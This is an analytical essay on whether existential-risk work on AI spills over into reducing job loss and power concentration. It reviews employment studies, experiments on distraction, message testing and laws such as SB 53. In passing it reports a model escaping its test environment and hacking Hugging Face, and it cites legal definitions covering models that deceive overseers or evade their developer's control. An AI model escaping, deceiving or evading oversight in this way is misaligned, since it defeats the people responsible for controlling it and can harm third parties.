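# Does Work on Existential Risk from AI Also Reduce Job Loss and the Concentration of Power?

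## What the question asks and what would count as an answer

Existential-risk work on AI aims mainly to prevent a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. It includes laboratory research on controlling AI systems, open letters, legislation, grants and the founding of companies. This work may also affect employers' hiring and the few firms that build the most capable AI models, and so change what happens to jobs, wealth and political influence, even when the people doing it have none of these in mind. The question is whether it does, in which direction, and by how much.

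An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or its control over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) notes that his definition and Toby Ord's later one also cover a collapse from which society never recovers and a lasting dystopia. The usual AI example is a system that escapes its developers' control and that nobody can shut down. Another is a permanent dictatorship that relies on AI surveillance, so extreme concentration of power can itself be an existential risk.

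Near-term harms are those already under way or expected within a few years. The two relevant here are labour displacement and power concentration. Labour displacement means that workers lose jobs, hours or entry to an occupation because AI does the tasks, as when a graduate cannot find a first job in customer service because a chatbot answers the queries. Power concentration means that a few people, companies or states hold a growing share of wealth, capability or political influence, as when a government comes to depend on a single AI supplier and can no longer risk offending it.

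In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) find that writers use "near-term" for four separate things: how advanced the AI system is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Discussions of job loss mix all four. Today's chatbots may already be keeping some young people from getting their first job. A far more capable system might replace most office workers ten or fifteen years from now, with effects that are larger and much harder to forecast. Here "near-term" means only that the harm arrives soon.

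A spillover is an effect that existential-risk work has on a near-term harm it was not mainly meant to address. Suppose a safety team fears losing control of an AI system that can do a week's work unsupervised, so it builds a test for that ability. If a labour ministry then uses the results to plan retraining, the improvement in its plan is a spillover. Spillovers can also be bad. For example, employers might use the same test to choose which staff to replace.

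The counterfactual is what would have happened without the work. If the ministry would have commissioned a similar test six months later, the safety team deserves credit for only six months of better planning.

People who say that existential-risk work "also helps workers" may mean any of three things. They may mean a side benefit, like the ministry's plan. They may mean a benefit that was the aim all along. For example, if a foundation funds research on preventing AI-assisted coups because it fears a permanent dictatorship, reducing the concentration of power is its goal. Or they may mean that the two problems share a cause, in which case work on one helps with the other if it acts on that cause, but not if it acts only on a later effect. Smoking causes both lung cancer and heart disease, so a doctor who persuades a patient to stop smoking helps with both, while a surgeon who removes a tumour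 does nothing for the patient's heart.

### Five paths and four questions

An effect could travel from existential-risk work to workers, or to the distribution of power, along five paths.

The most visible link is attention. Warnings about extinction put AI on front pages, which may also draw attention to job loss. But they may instead cause crowding out, where attention, money or political effort devoted to one problem reduces what another receives. Critics allege this when they call extinction a distraction, as in Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*.

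Work on existential risk can also affect the concentration of power through regulation. A law that requires AI developers to disclose dangers gives outsiders leverage over powerful companies, though it may also favour companies that are already large if compliance is expensive. Legislators can support such a law for different reasons. *Bridging the gap* argues for an "incompletely theorized agreement" on AI policy, a legal term for people agreeing on a measure while disagreeing about the reasons for it.

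Safety research also produces knowledge and tools, such as tests, datasets and training methods, which other people use for other purposes. For example, a technique that makes a model easier to control will often also help companies sell it.

A fourth path is through money and companies. Donors fund research jobs that would not otherwise exist, and founders who set out to make AI safe end up running businesses that hire, compete, lobby and sometimes become very rich.

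The last path is the pace of development. Slowing AI down gives workers and governments more time to adapt, but also delays any benefits they would get from it. Speeding it up has the opposite effects, whatever the motive.

One measure can travel several of these paths at once and do good on one while doing harm on another. Eight cases follow, from public warnings about extinction to proposals for slowing AI development, and the same questions apply to each:

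1. What did people do for the sake of catastrophic risk?
2. By what path could it reach workers or the distribution of power?
3. What has anyone observed at the far end of that path?
4. What would probably have happened anyway?

Anyone with some imagination can answer the second question, but that answer alone only describes how something might work. A case counts as help only if there is an identifiable change in workers' prospects or in who holds power, and a reason to think that the change would otherwise have come later or never. "It made no difference" is also a valid answer, provided that somebody has checked for such a change.

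### Shared causes, different remedies

Those who expect existential-risk work to help with present harms usually start their argument with competition. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that competition gives companies an incentive to automate human labour and to put profits ahead of safety, which could lead to mass unemployment and dependence on AI systems. They also argue that AI could widen existing inequalities of power until a global totalitarian regime becomes unshakable. Existential-risk work has historically meant targeted interventions, such as technical research on AI control. Because they see ongoing harms and existential risks as "deeply intertwined", they want this work to include broad interventions too, such as safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI.

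In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) call the split between near-term and long-term camps a mistake. They suggest that researchers on present harms could use the forecasting and contingency planning that their long-term colleagues do. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, lists three kinds of work that serve both horizons: changing what AI researchers regard as their responsibility, technical research on safer designs, and policy. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the split leads people to neglect problems in between, such as an injustice caused by today's systems that turns into lasting inequality.

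Timing may also link the problems. Holden Karnofsky suggests in *"Technological unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI* that people overstate the gap between technological unemployment, which they tend to expect soon, and world-transforming AI, which they tend to expect much later. If he is right, gaining a year to prepare for one would give us roughly a year more for the other.

Much of this literature, however, argues in the opposite direction, that addressing the near-term problems of AI would also reduce existential risk. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen describe present-day AI as a possible "existential risk factor", meaning something that makes a catastrophe more likely without being one. Their examples include rivalry between states that discourages coordination and safety precautions. Stephen Casper, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people who work on existential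 risk debate, urges his readers to work on near-term problems, including unemployment, because the tools, laws and allies gained there would later help with existential safety. If both arguments are sound, people who protect workers also reduce existential risk, but it does not follow that people who reduce existential risk protect workers.

The sceptical view is that these problems need different remedies. Alignment is the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. An employer who buys a perfectly aligned system can still use it to replace staff, and may replace more of them because the system is dependable. People who lose work need income, retraining or bargaining power. A country worried that a company has too much power needs competition law or taxes. Research on controlling AI produces none of these, so on this view there is no reason to expect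 it to help, even if the problems share many causes. The researcher Paul Christiano defended a narrower separation, between alignment and its near-term applications, in the post that prompted Casper to write.

Differences in values push the remedies further apart. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, challenge the stereotype of two hostile camps. They find that people on both sides worry about competitive pressure and limited accountability, and support many of the same policies. But they also find that the alignment side seeks to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, and looks for technical solutions to abstractly stated problems, while the ethics side focuses on those who carry the heaviest burdens now. The two sides also disagree about how likely an uncontrollable AI system is, which leads to disputes over money and urgency.

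Both positions can be correct about different work. Research that makes one company's model more controllable either leaves competition unchanged or intensifies it by giving that company a better product. A binding limit on how fast every company may develop AI restrains competition directly. If the shared-cause argument is right, existential-risk work should help workers mostly when it restrains competition, and rarely when it improves the companies' models.

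A measure can lower one risk and raise another even when competition drives both. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues propose restricting access to the most dangerous models as one remedy against AI-assisted bioterrorism, but this leaves capability in fewer hands.

### AI and employment so far

Judging whether a measure helped workers requires knowing how AI has affected them. As of autumn 2026, the evidence points to little damage overall but a real problem for one group, and economists disagree about the cause of that problem.

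In the widely discussed *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, from January 2021 to June 2026, at a fixed set of American firms that use the payroll company ADP. They ranked occupations by how far language models could take over their tasks, then divided them into five groups. They found no economy-wide job loss. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and by about 4% in the most exposed group.

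Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% from its November 2022 level in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the November 2022 level is 100, employment in the exposed jobs is at 89 and would be at 110 had it kept pace with the others. The paper's headline figure is a gap of 19%, because 89 is 19% below 110. About half of that gap is an actual fall in employment and the other half is growth that didn't happen, so the figure does not mean that AI has eliminated a fifth of these jobs. On the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025.

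The details are fairly consistent with AI being the cause. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI mainly to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they use it to complement their own work. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people, with little sign that they dismiss more of them, and base pay has not shown a similar decline. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes in a briefing that other researchers have since found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in jobs exposed to AI in the United States and Britain.

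But the 19% is a counterfactual claim. It assumes that, without AI, the exposed occupations would have fared like the less exposed ones, and that assumption is wrong if anything else hit the exposed occupations at the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that their sample shows a larger gap than national surveys do. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, the summary they published with the August update, they write that they cannot yet say definitively whether AI is the cause.

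According to Fortune (2026), entry-level hiring fell by 14% to 29%, depending on the country, while senior hiring rose by 5% to 21%. The leading alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall is remote work. Many jobs that a language model can do are also jobs that a person can do from home, so a study that measures only one kind of exposure may credit it with the effect of the other. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. They compared how hiring changed in more and less exposed occupations, regions and firms, then included both kinds of exposure in the same estimate. They report that the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

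The timing of the fall in junior hiring is also evidence against AI being its only cause. David Deming, a Harvard economist, says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the fall began about six months before ChatGPT existed. OPB also reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York analysis, which found that companies are less willing to hire recent graduates into jobs that can be done remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in unemployment among younger workers.

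The Stanford economists have replies. Their gap survives a control for remote work, for which they drew partly on data that Lambert and Schindler supplied. By November 2022, they add, the exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the rest, so the later decline is more than the pandemic unwinding. The widening since July 2025 seems to me awkward

 for an explanation that rests on a shift in working habits from the pandemic years, although remote work may act on hiring slowly. Lambert and Schindler, in a version posted on 3 September 2026, still call the verdict against AI premature.

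The two explanations may also combine. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* proposes that the pandemic's shift to remote work broke junior office jobs into routine digital tasks, which AI could then take over. If so, the blame could not be cleanly divided between remote work and AI.

Unemployment figures give less support to the idea of an AI shock. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that 85% of young American graduates work in occupations that have grown strongly in recent years. Unemployment has risen over three years among young people with and without degrees, although those without are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. The institute infers that AI is probably not driving the weakness in the job market. The unemployment figures are still compatible with the payroll findings, because a graduate who fails to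 become a programmer and takes a warehouse job has lost entry to an occupation but is not unemployed.

Economists with payroll records on millions of people cannot yet agree whether AI itself has reduced employment among young workers, and a single law or open letter would have a far smaller effect on the same statistics. Evidence in the eight cases therefore has to come from steps that precede any change in employment, such as a legal protection that an employee has used, a dataset that a labour economist relied on, or a grant that paid for a post. The payroll records are still useful for indicating which remedies would reach the people affected. If the damage is mostly hiring that never happens, a rule that makes employers report layoffs will miss most of it.

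## Public warnings about extinction and concern for present harms

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research group in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two months earlier the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, had asked developers in an open letter to pause training the most powerful systems. Warnings like these could affect workers only by changing what people worry about. If they do, they may also change what editors print, what foundations fund and which bills legislators take up.

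### The distraction argument

Critics objected even before the May statement. On 15 May, after Hinton had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. In June, the Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that talk of doomsday does harm in two ways. The idea of an all-powerful machine drives countries to compete to develop it, which brings tech firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. Such talk also lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate, which is itself a concentration of influence.

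Most of the early critics focused on bias, disinformation and surveillance. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also raised concerns about workers in the Noema essay that called AI's existential risk an illusion. They doubted that research and regulation on AI's impact on labour had become less important than work on extinction, and argued that work on extinction could displace work on labour. Governments pass a limited number of laws each year, academics can study only so many risks, and public discussion tends to settle on a single subject because people take cues from each other about what matters. The essay also argues that rules designed against a rogue AI, such as limits on releasing models openly, could make it harder to prevent monopolies.

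El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, applies the argument directly to labour displacement and power concentration. He claims that fear of superintelligence diverts money and policy attention, lets dominant firms pose as the only credible guardians of safety and so escape antitrust law, and persuades the public to accept present harms as necessary to avoid an apocalypse. He calls these consequences observable but does not measure them.

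People still make this complaint. In *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, published in November 2026, Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Mills (2026) that of course we should worry about the apocalypse. But he fears that panic about it will leave no room to discuss anything else, including policies that would encourage employers to use AI to augment work rather than automate it.

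Applied to jobs and power, the argument runs as follows:

1. The public, funders and legislators can attend to only a few problems at a time.
2. Warnings about extinction take up a substantial share of the attention they give to AI.
3. Without the warnings, much of that share would have gone to harms such as job loss and the concentration of power.

*Conclusion:* the warnings leave those harms with less attention, and therefore with less money and fewer laws.

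Hardly anyone disputes that attention is limited. The weak point in the argument that warnings about extinction divert attention from present harms is the assumption that it would otherwise have gone to those harms. Someone who reads an article about extinction might otherwise have spent those five minutes on football, in which case the warning takes nothing away from workers. Or the article might be what first interests her in AI and lead her to read about layoffs the next week, in which case it helps them. Evidence is needed to settle which of these is common, but for most of 2023 people on both sides asserted an answer without looking for any.

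In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) analyse a slightly different version, which they assembled from newspapers and blogs. In that version, talk of existential risk supposedly distracts from present harms through four effects: it feeds hype and investment, it lets tech executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies steer the conversation towards the future, and it turns legislators' attention to hypothetical systems. They ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

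Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. They concede that executives are prominent in the debate, but reply that tobacco and energy executives were prominent too, while playing down the risks of their products. On companies steering the conversation, they point out that Google's chief executive called his company's biased image generator "unacceptable" and took it offline, which a company trying to keep attention on distant risks would be unlikely to do. Their evidence on legislators comes largely from California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported, though there may be some trade-offs.

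I find this persuasive on hype and less so on legislators.

The Californian bill took up some of legislators' time even though the governor vetoed it, because they had to debate and pass it first. Deepfakes are also a different harm from job loss and the concentration of power. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter.

### What extinction headlines did to readers' concerns

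The best test of the argument on individual people is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and they registered their hypotheses in advance.

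The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

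Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated only AI's capability to cause each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened. In the third, they asked all three questions.

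The extinction headlines did what one would expect to fear of extinction. On a five-point scale, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Their effects on ratings of immediate harms are the ones that bear on distraction:

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
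|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines made no difference. With 69 registered hypotheses, some small p-values will occur by chance, and the adjustment corrects for that. Only the effect in the first row is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it is an increase in concern.

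The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment is the only result that looks like distraction, and it narrowly misses the threshold. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one picked at random. A rough calculation from the third experiment's coefficients and unadjusted p-values suggests that any true fall on the ten-point scales was probably smaller than 0.2 points. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, at least for people who have just read five headlines.

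Participants in every group thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, and they counted job losses among the most pressing. However, Hoes and Gilardi report effects for immediate harms as a category, so concern about jobs could have changed separately without showing up in these figures. The immediate harms they name also include bias and misinformation, but not the concentration of power.

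A more basic limit is that ratings don't force participants to choose between risks. A participant can give both extinction and unemployment nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. The first two experiments also asked people to rank risks and to sign a petition, which comes closer to a real choice, but the published test of distraction uses only the ratings. A single sitting also can't reproduce three years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of present problems, which is more cautious than her paper's title.

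*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

At least one prominent critic has given up both versions of the argument. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, wrote after the Zurich paper appeared that he had been wrong about distraction and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He distinguishes individuals' opinions from the advocacy coalitions that influence policy, and thinks the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other's work despite their reluctance to cooperate.

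### Searches, followers and grants

Evidence about institutions is thinner. Swoboda and colleagues draw much of it from Grunewald (2023), who looked for signs of distraction in the months after the spring 2023 warnings. Grunewald works in AI governance and leans towards the existential-risk side, but openly acknowledges how weak each piece of evidence is.

The most elaborate piece uses Google searches from January 2022 onwards. When ChatGPT makes the news, people search more for all AI topics, so a correlation between searches for extinction and searches for algorithmic bias would be weak evidence that one affects the other. Grunewald therefore assumes a causal model in which general interest in AI drives both, and estimates how much interest in existential risk changes interest in another topic when general interest in AI is held constant. The effects are in standard deviations, which measure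 how much a topic's search interest normally varies. An effect of 0.3 would lift a topic from its median level to about its 62nd percentile.

Interest in existential risk had no effect distinguishable from zero on searches for ten of 14 topics. It appeared to raise searches for the linguist Emily Bender, a leading critic of AI hype, by 0.4 standard deviations, and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, by 0.3 (95% interval from 0.06 to 0.49). It appeared to lower searches for copyright by 0.3 (from 0.10 to 0.44) and for "AI ethics" by 0.1. Grunewald finds the results reassuring, except possibly for copyright, but the interval for AI ethics also excludes zero.

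These estimates depend on the model's assumption that nothing else affects both kinds of search. A televised hearing that covered extinction and copyright on the same day would break that assumption. Grunewald checked the model by applying it to people who warn about existential risk, since search interest in them should clearly rise. It rose by 0.3 for the computer scientist Stuart Russell and by 0.1 for Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known person warning of AI doom, but fell by 0.1 for Paul Christiano. The model found a bigger benefit for the Algorithmic Justice League than for Yudkowsky, so it probably can't be trusted to measure effects of this size. The copyright result is also hard to interpret, because most searches for copyright have nothing to do with AI, and they rose a good deal over the period despite the negative estimate.

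Follower counts are easier to interpret. On Twitter, now X, people who work on present harms gained followers at least as fast during and after the wave of extinction coverage as before it. The counts for Bender, Narayanan and Signal president Meredith Whittaker all jumped suddenly. Some of the new followers may have been interested in the dispute about extinction, since journalists who cover a warning like to quote someone who disagrees with it. Those followers would still have given the critics a bigger audience for whatever they said next.

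Funding for work on present harms also continued. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which is nearly four times as much per year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, founded by the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but did not say over what period. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may predate the warnings. The increases also don't prove that the warnings diverted no money, because almost everything connected with AI attracted more money in 2023. The grants do rule out the worst version of the distraction argument, in which funders abandon present harms for extinction.

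All of this evidence bears only indirectly on job loss and the concentration of power. Grunewald's search topics include neither, and the organisations in the grant data work mostly on bias and discrimination. Search data on AI and unemployment would have been just as easy to collect.

Grunewald does describe one case in which an official agenda set jobs aside. The British government held an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Of its four roundtables on risks, three dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said beforehand that they did not mean to minimise wider harms, including "the potential for mass automation", but that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with them. Grunewald finds this reasonable because summits are suited to global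 problems, just as climate summits do not discuss litter. Swoboda and colleagues agree. But the organisers did consider automation and leave it to others, as we would expect if existential risk were crowding out concern about jobs. Whether workers lost anything depends on whether those other processes dealt with automation, and on whether the summit would have happened without the fear of catastrophe. It probably would not have happened on that scale, in which case it did not take up time that would otherwise have gone to jobs.

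The 2023 US Executive Order on AI, discussed in the next section, also covered both job displacement and catastrophic risks.

### Whether warnings help

A warning about extinction does not distract people from job loss if their concern about jobs stays the same. It helps only if it raises that concern or increases support for something that would protect workers. The Zurich experiments are weak evidence that warnings help, although advocates sometimes treat them as proof that warnings both help and do not distract. Only the first experiment found a reliable increase in concern about immediate harms, and the increase in the third was small enough to be due to chance. Even if the increase is real, it is less than a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

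Warnings may do more to increase support for regulation in general. In a self-published pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Afterwards, 56% said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation of AI. That is a large shift for three minutes' reading, although people who have just read an alarming article can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Federal regulation could also mean anything from a testing requirement to a tax on automation, and only some of these measures would help workers.

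Outside experiments, the warnings seem to have held public attention only briefly. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tracked worldwide Google searches from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked with the May 2023 statement and otherwise stayed very low. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when they rose along with news coverage of a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. If the public barely searched for extinction, the topic cannot have drawn much attention away from jobs or toward them.

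Polls show a similar gap between belief and priority. The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). While 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who said extinction was likely, or a quarter of all voters surveyed, did not rank AI that highly.

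Blue Rose Research (2026), an American polling firm, found in January 2026 that AI ranked only 29th out of 39 issues but had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other. The survey does not show how much of that gain came from fear of extinction and how much from concern about jobs, electricity bills or children's use of chatbots.

### Campaigns that start with jobs

Some people who want action on catastrophic risk have concluded that they should talk about other issues first. Trippenbach and colleagues, from the Seismic Foundation, the communications agency Blue State and the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, studied what would get the public to press for AI policy. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and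 existential risk.

Respondents saw four randomly chosen messages at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Each person did this 15 times. This method measures how messages fare against each other, which the Zurich ratings do not. Jobs ranked first, followed by children. Existential risk ranked last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Jobs easily beat existential risk when the two compete directly for the public's attention, which is evidence against the view that talk of extinction is drowning out concern about jobs.

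The test measures only what people say would move them, and three messages per theme are a small sample of the possible ones. One badly received message about an AI therapist lowered the score for the whole mental health theme. Inequality, the theme closest to the concentration of wealth, also did poorly overall, although it was the strongest theme among people aged 25 to 34.

People's behaviour also seems to support this, though the evidence is only a comparison of two events. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the largest protest ever held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town against a proposed data centre. About 300 people came to the protest, which was held in London in February 2026. More than 1,800 signed the petition, and the project did not go ahead. Signing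 a petition takes less effort than attending a protest, but the town is also much smaller than London.

*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, lays out a script. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen, which shows researchers which sentences gain or lose their support. Engagious ran sessions in July and August 2026 with conservative and liberal men and women. Its summary doesn't name a client or give the number of participants. The script that worked opened with present problems, jobs first among them, and then described a recent incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. It turned to catastrophe only after that, and finally to regulation.

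In the July round, the script did not yet include the incident and based its case for worrying about catastrophe on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The story of a real break-in was much more convincing, even though most participants had never heard of it. Participants in the July round also supported the proposed regulations whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so the extinction warning added little to their support, at least for them.

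Campaigns on existential risk now have a reason to talk about jobs, but none of the policies at the end of the script would pay, retrain or protect anyone who loses one. Those policies are government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports, a "kill switch", tighter export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass AI safety laws, and more local say over data centres. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about everyday harms will lead to safety testing, independent audits, liability rules, transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers. Some of these measures would give outsiders some control over powerful companies, but none would do much for a graduate who cannot get a first job.

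Campaigners could therefore end up using concern about jobs to win laws about something else. The critics of 2023 did not foresee this kind of crowding out, which would happen even while people were talking about jobs. Trippenbach and colleagues worry about the reverse, that public pressure will produce shallow fixes, such as age limits on chatbots, that do nothing about catastrophe. They call the hoped-for spillover "contingent".

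Some money for existential-risk work also funds public discussion of jobs. An April article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described an eight-week fellowship for online creators, part of a drive by people in AI safety to warn the public about superintelligence. Fellows had to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation or the risk of catastrophe. The fellowship could reach people who would not otherwise have heard about AI's effects on jobs, although creators could also meet the requirement by covering only catastrophe.

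In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 survey of five countries, 57% of respondents were already worried about AI's effect on employment, so workers may not need more talk about jobs. A different obstacle emerged in the focus groups behind the message test, where people who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political issue and tended to regard retraining as their own responsibility. A campaign that changed these views would help workers in a way that the extinction warnings have not, but it would need to ask for policies that protect them.

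## Laws written for catastrophic risk

Most of the policies those campaigns ask for, such as incident reports and whistleblower protections, are already law somewhere. Courts will enforce only a statute's wording, whatever its supporters hoped for, so the wording is where to look for benefits to workers or limits on powerful companies.

### The 2023 executive order

In October 2023, President Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which addressed both catastrophic risk and workers' interests. It required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. The order calls these models "dual-use foundation models" and defines them by the harm they could do, for example by helping a non-expert make a chemical weapon or by deceiving the people who oversee them. A model meets this definition even if its developer has added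 safeguards.

The same order lists supporting American workers among its eight principles. Under that principle, employers should not use AI in ways that undermine rights, worsen job quality or cause "harmful labor-force disruptions", and workers should have a say, including through collective bargaining. Biden also asked his economic advisers to report on AI's effects on the labour market and told the Labor Department to publish advice for employers. On the concentration of power, he committed the government to stopping dominant firms from using their hold on chips, computing power and data to disadvantage competitors. These provisions gave employees no rights they could enforce against their employers.

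Biden was close to the unions and would have had reason to include workers in any order on AI, so fear of catastrophe probably did not produce the labour provisions. But it did not keep them out of the order either. President Trump revoked the whole order on 20 January 2025, and later that month he told officials to review everything that agencies had done under it (Federal Register, 2025). He would probably have revoked a separate order on labour too, so there is little reason to think that workers lost out because the labour provisions were in the same order as those on bioweapons.

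### What counts as a catastrophe in California

The states then took the lead. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on catastrophic risk, in 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

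- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Job loss does not meet any part of this definition. If a bank replaces 5,000 clerks with an AI system, nobody dies, the clerks lose wages rather than property, and managers supervise the process. A gradual decline in graduate hiring is not a single incident either.

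The concentration of wealth falls outside the definition of catastrophic risk for the same reasons. In the case of political power, the definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal agency's contract with a developer. If the federal government used AI to entrench itself by lawful means, this would therefore not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, although a permanent dictatorship is one of the outcomes existential-risk researchers fear.

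SB 53 does let officials see more of what companies are doing. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries, by default every three months, of the risks from models that they use internally. This could matter for the concentration of power, since a company might gain a large advantage from a model that it never releases. But the summaries are confidential and concern catastrophic risk rather than commercial advantage. A late amendment removed them from the act's public disclosure requirements, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, so the public, rival companies and unions will not see them.

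### Protection for some employees

Only the whistleblower clauses of SB 53 give people rights as employees. Suppose an engineer who tests models for dangerous behaviour learns that her company is about to release a model that can help people make a bioweapon. She may tell the state Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager with power over the issue, and the company may not punish her for it. If it fires her and she shows that her report probably contributed to the firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have fired her anyway. She can ask the court for an order against the company while the case continues, and the court can award her legal fees if she wins.

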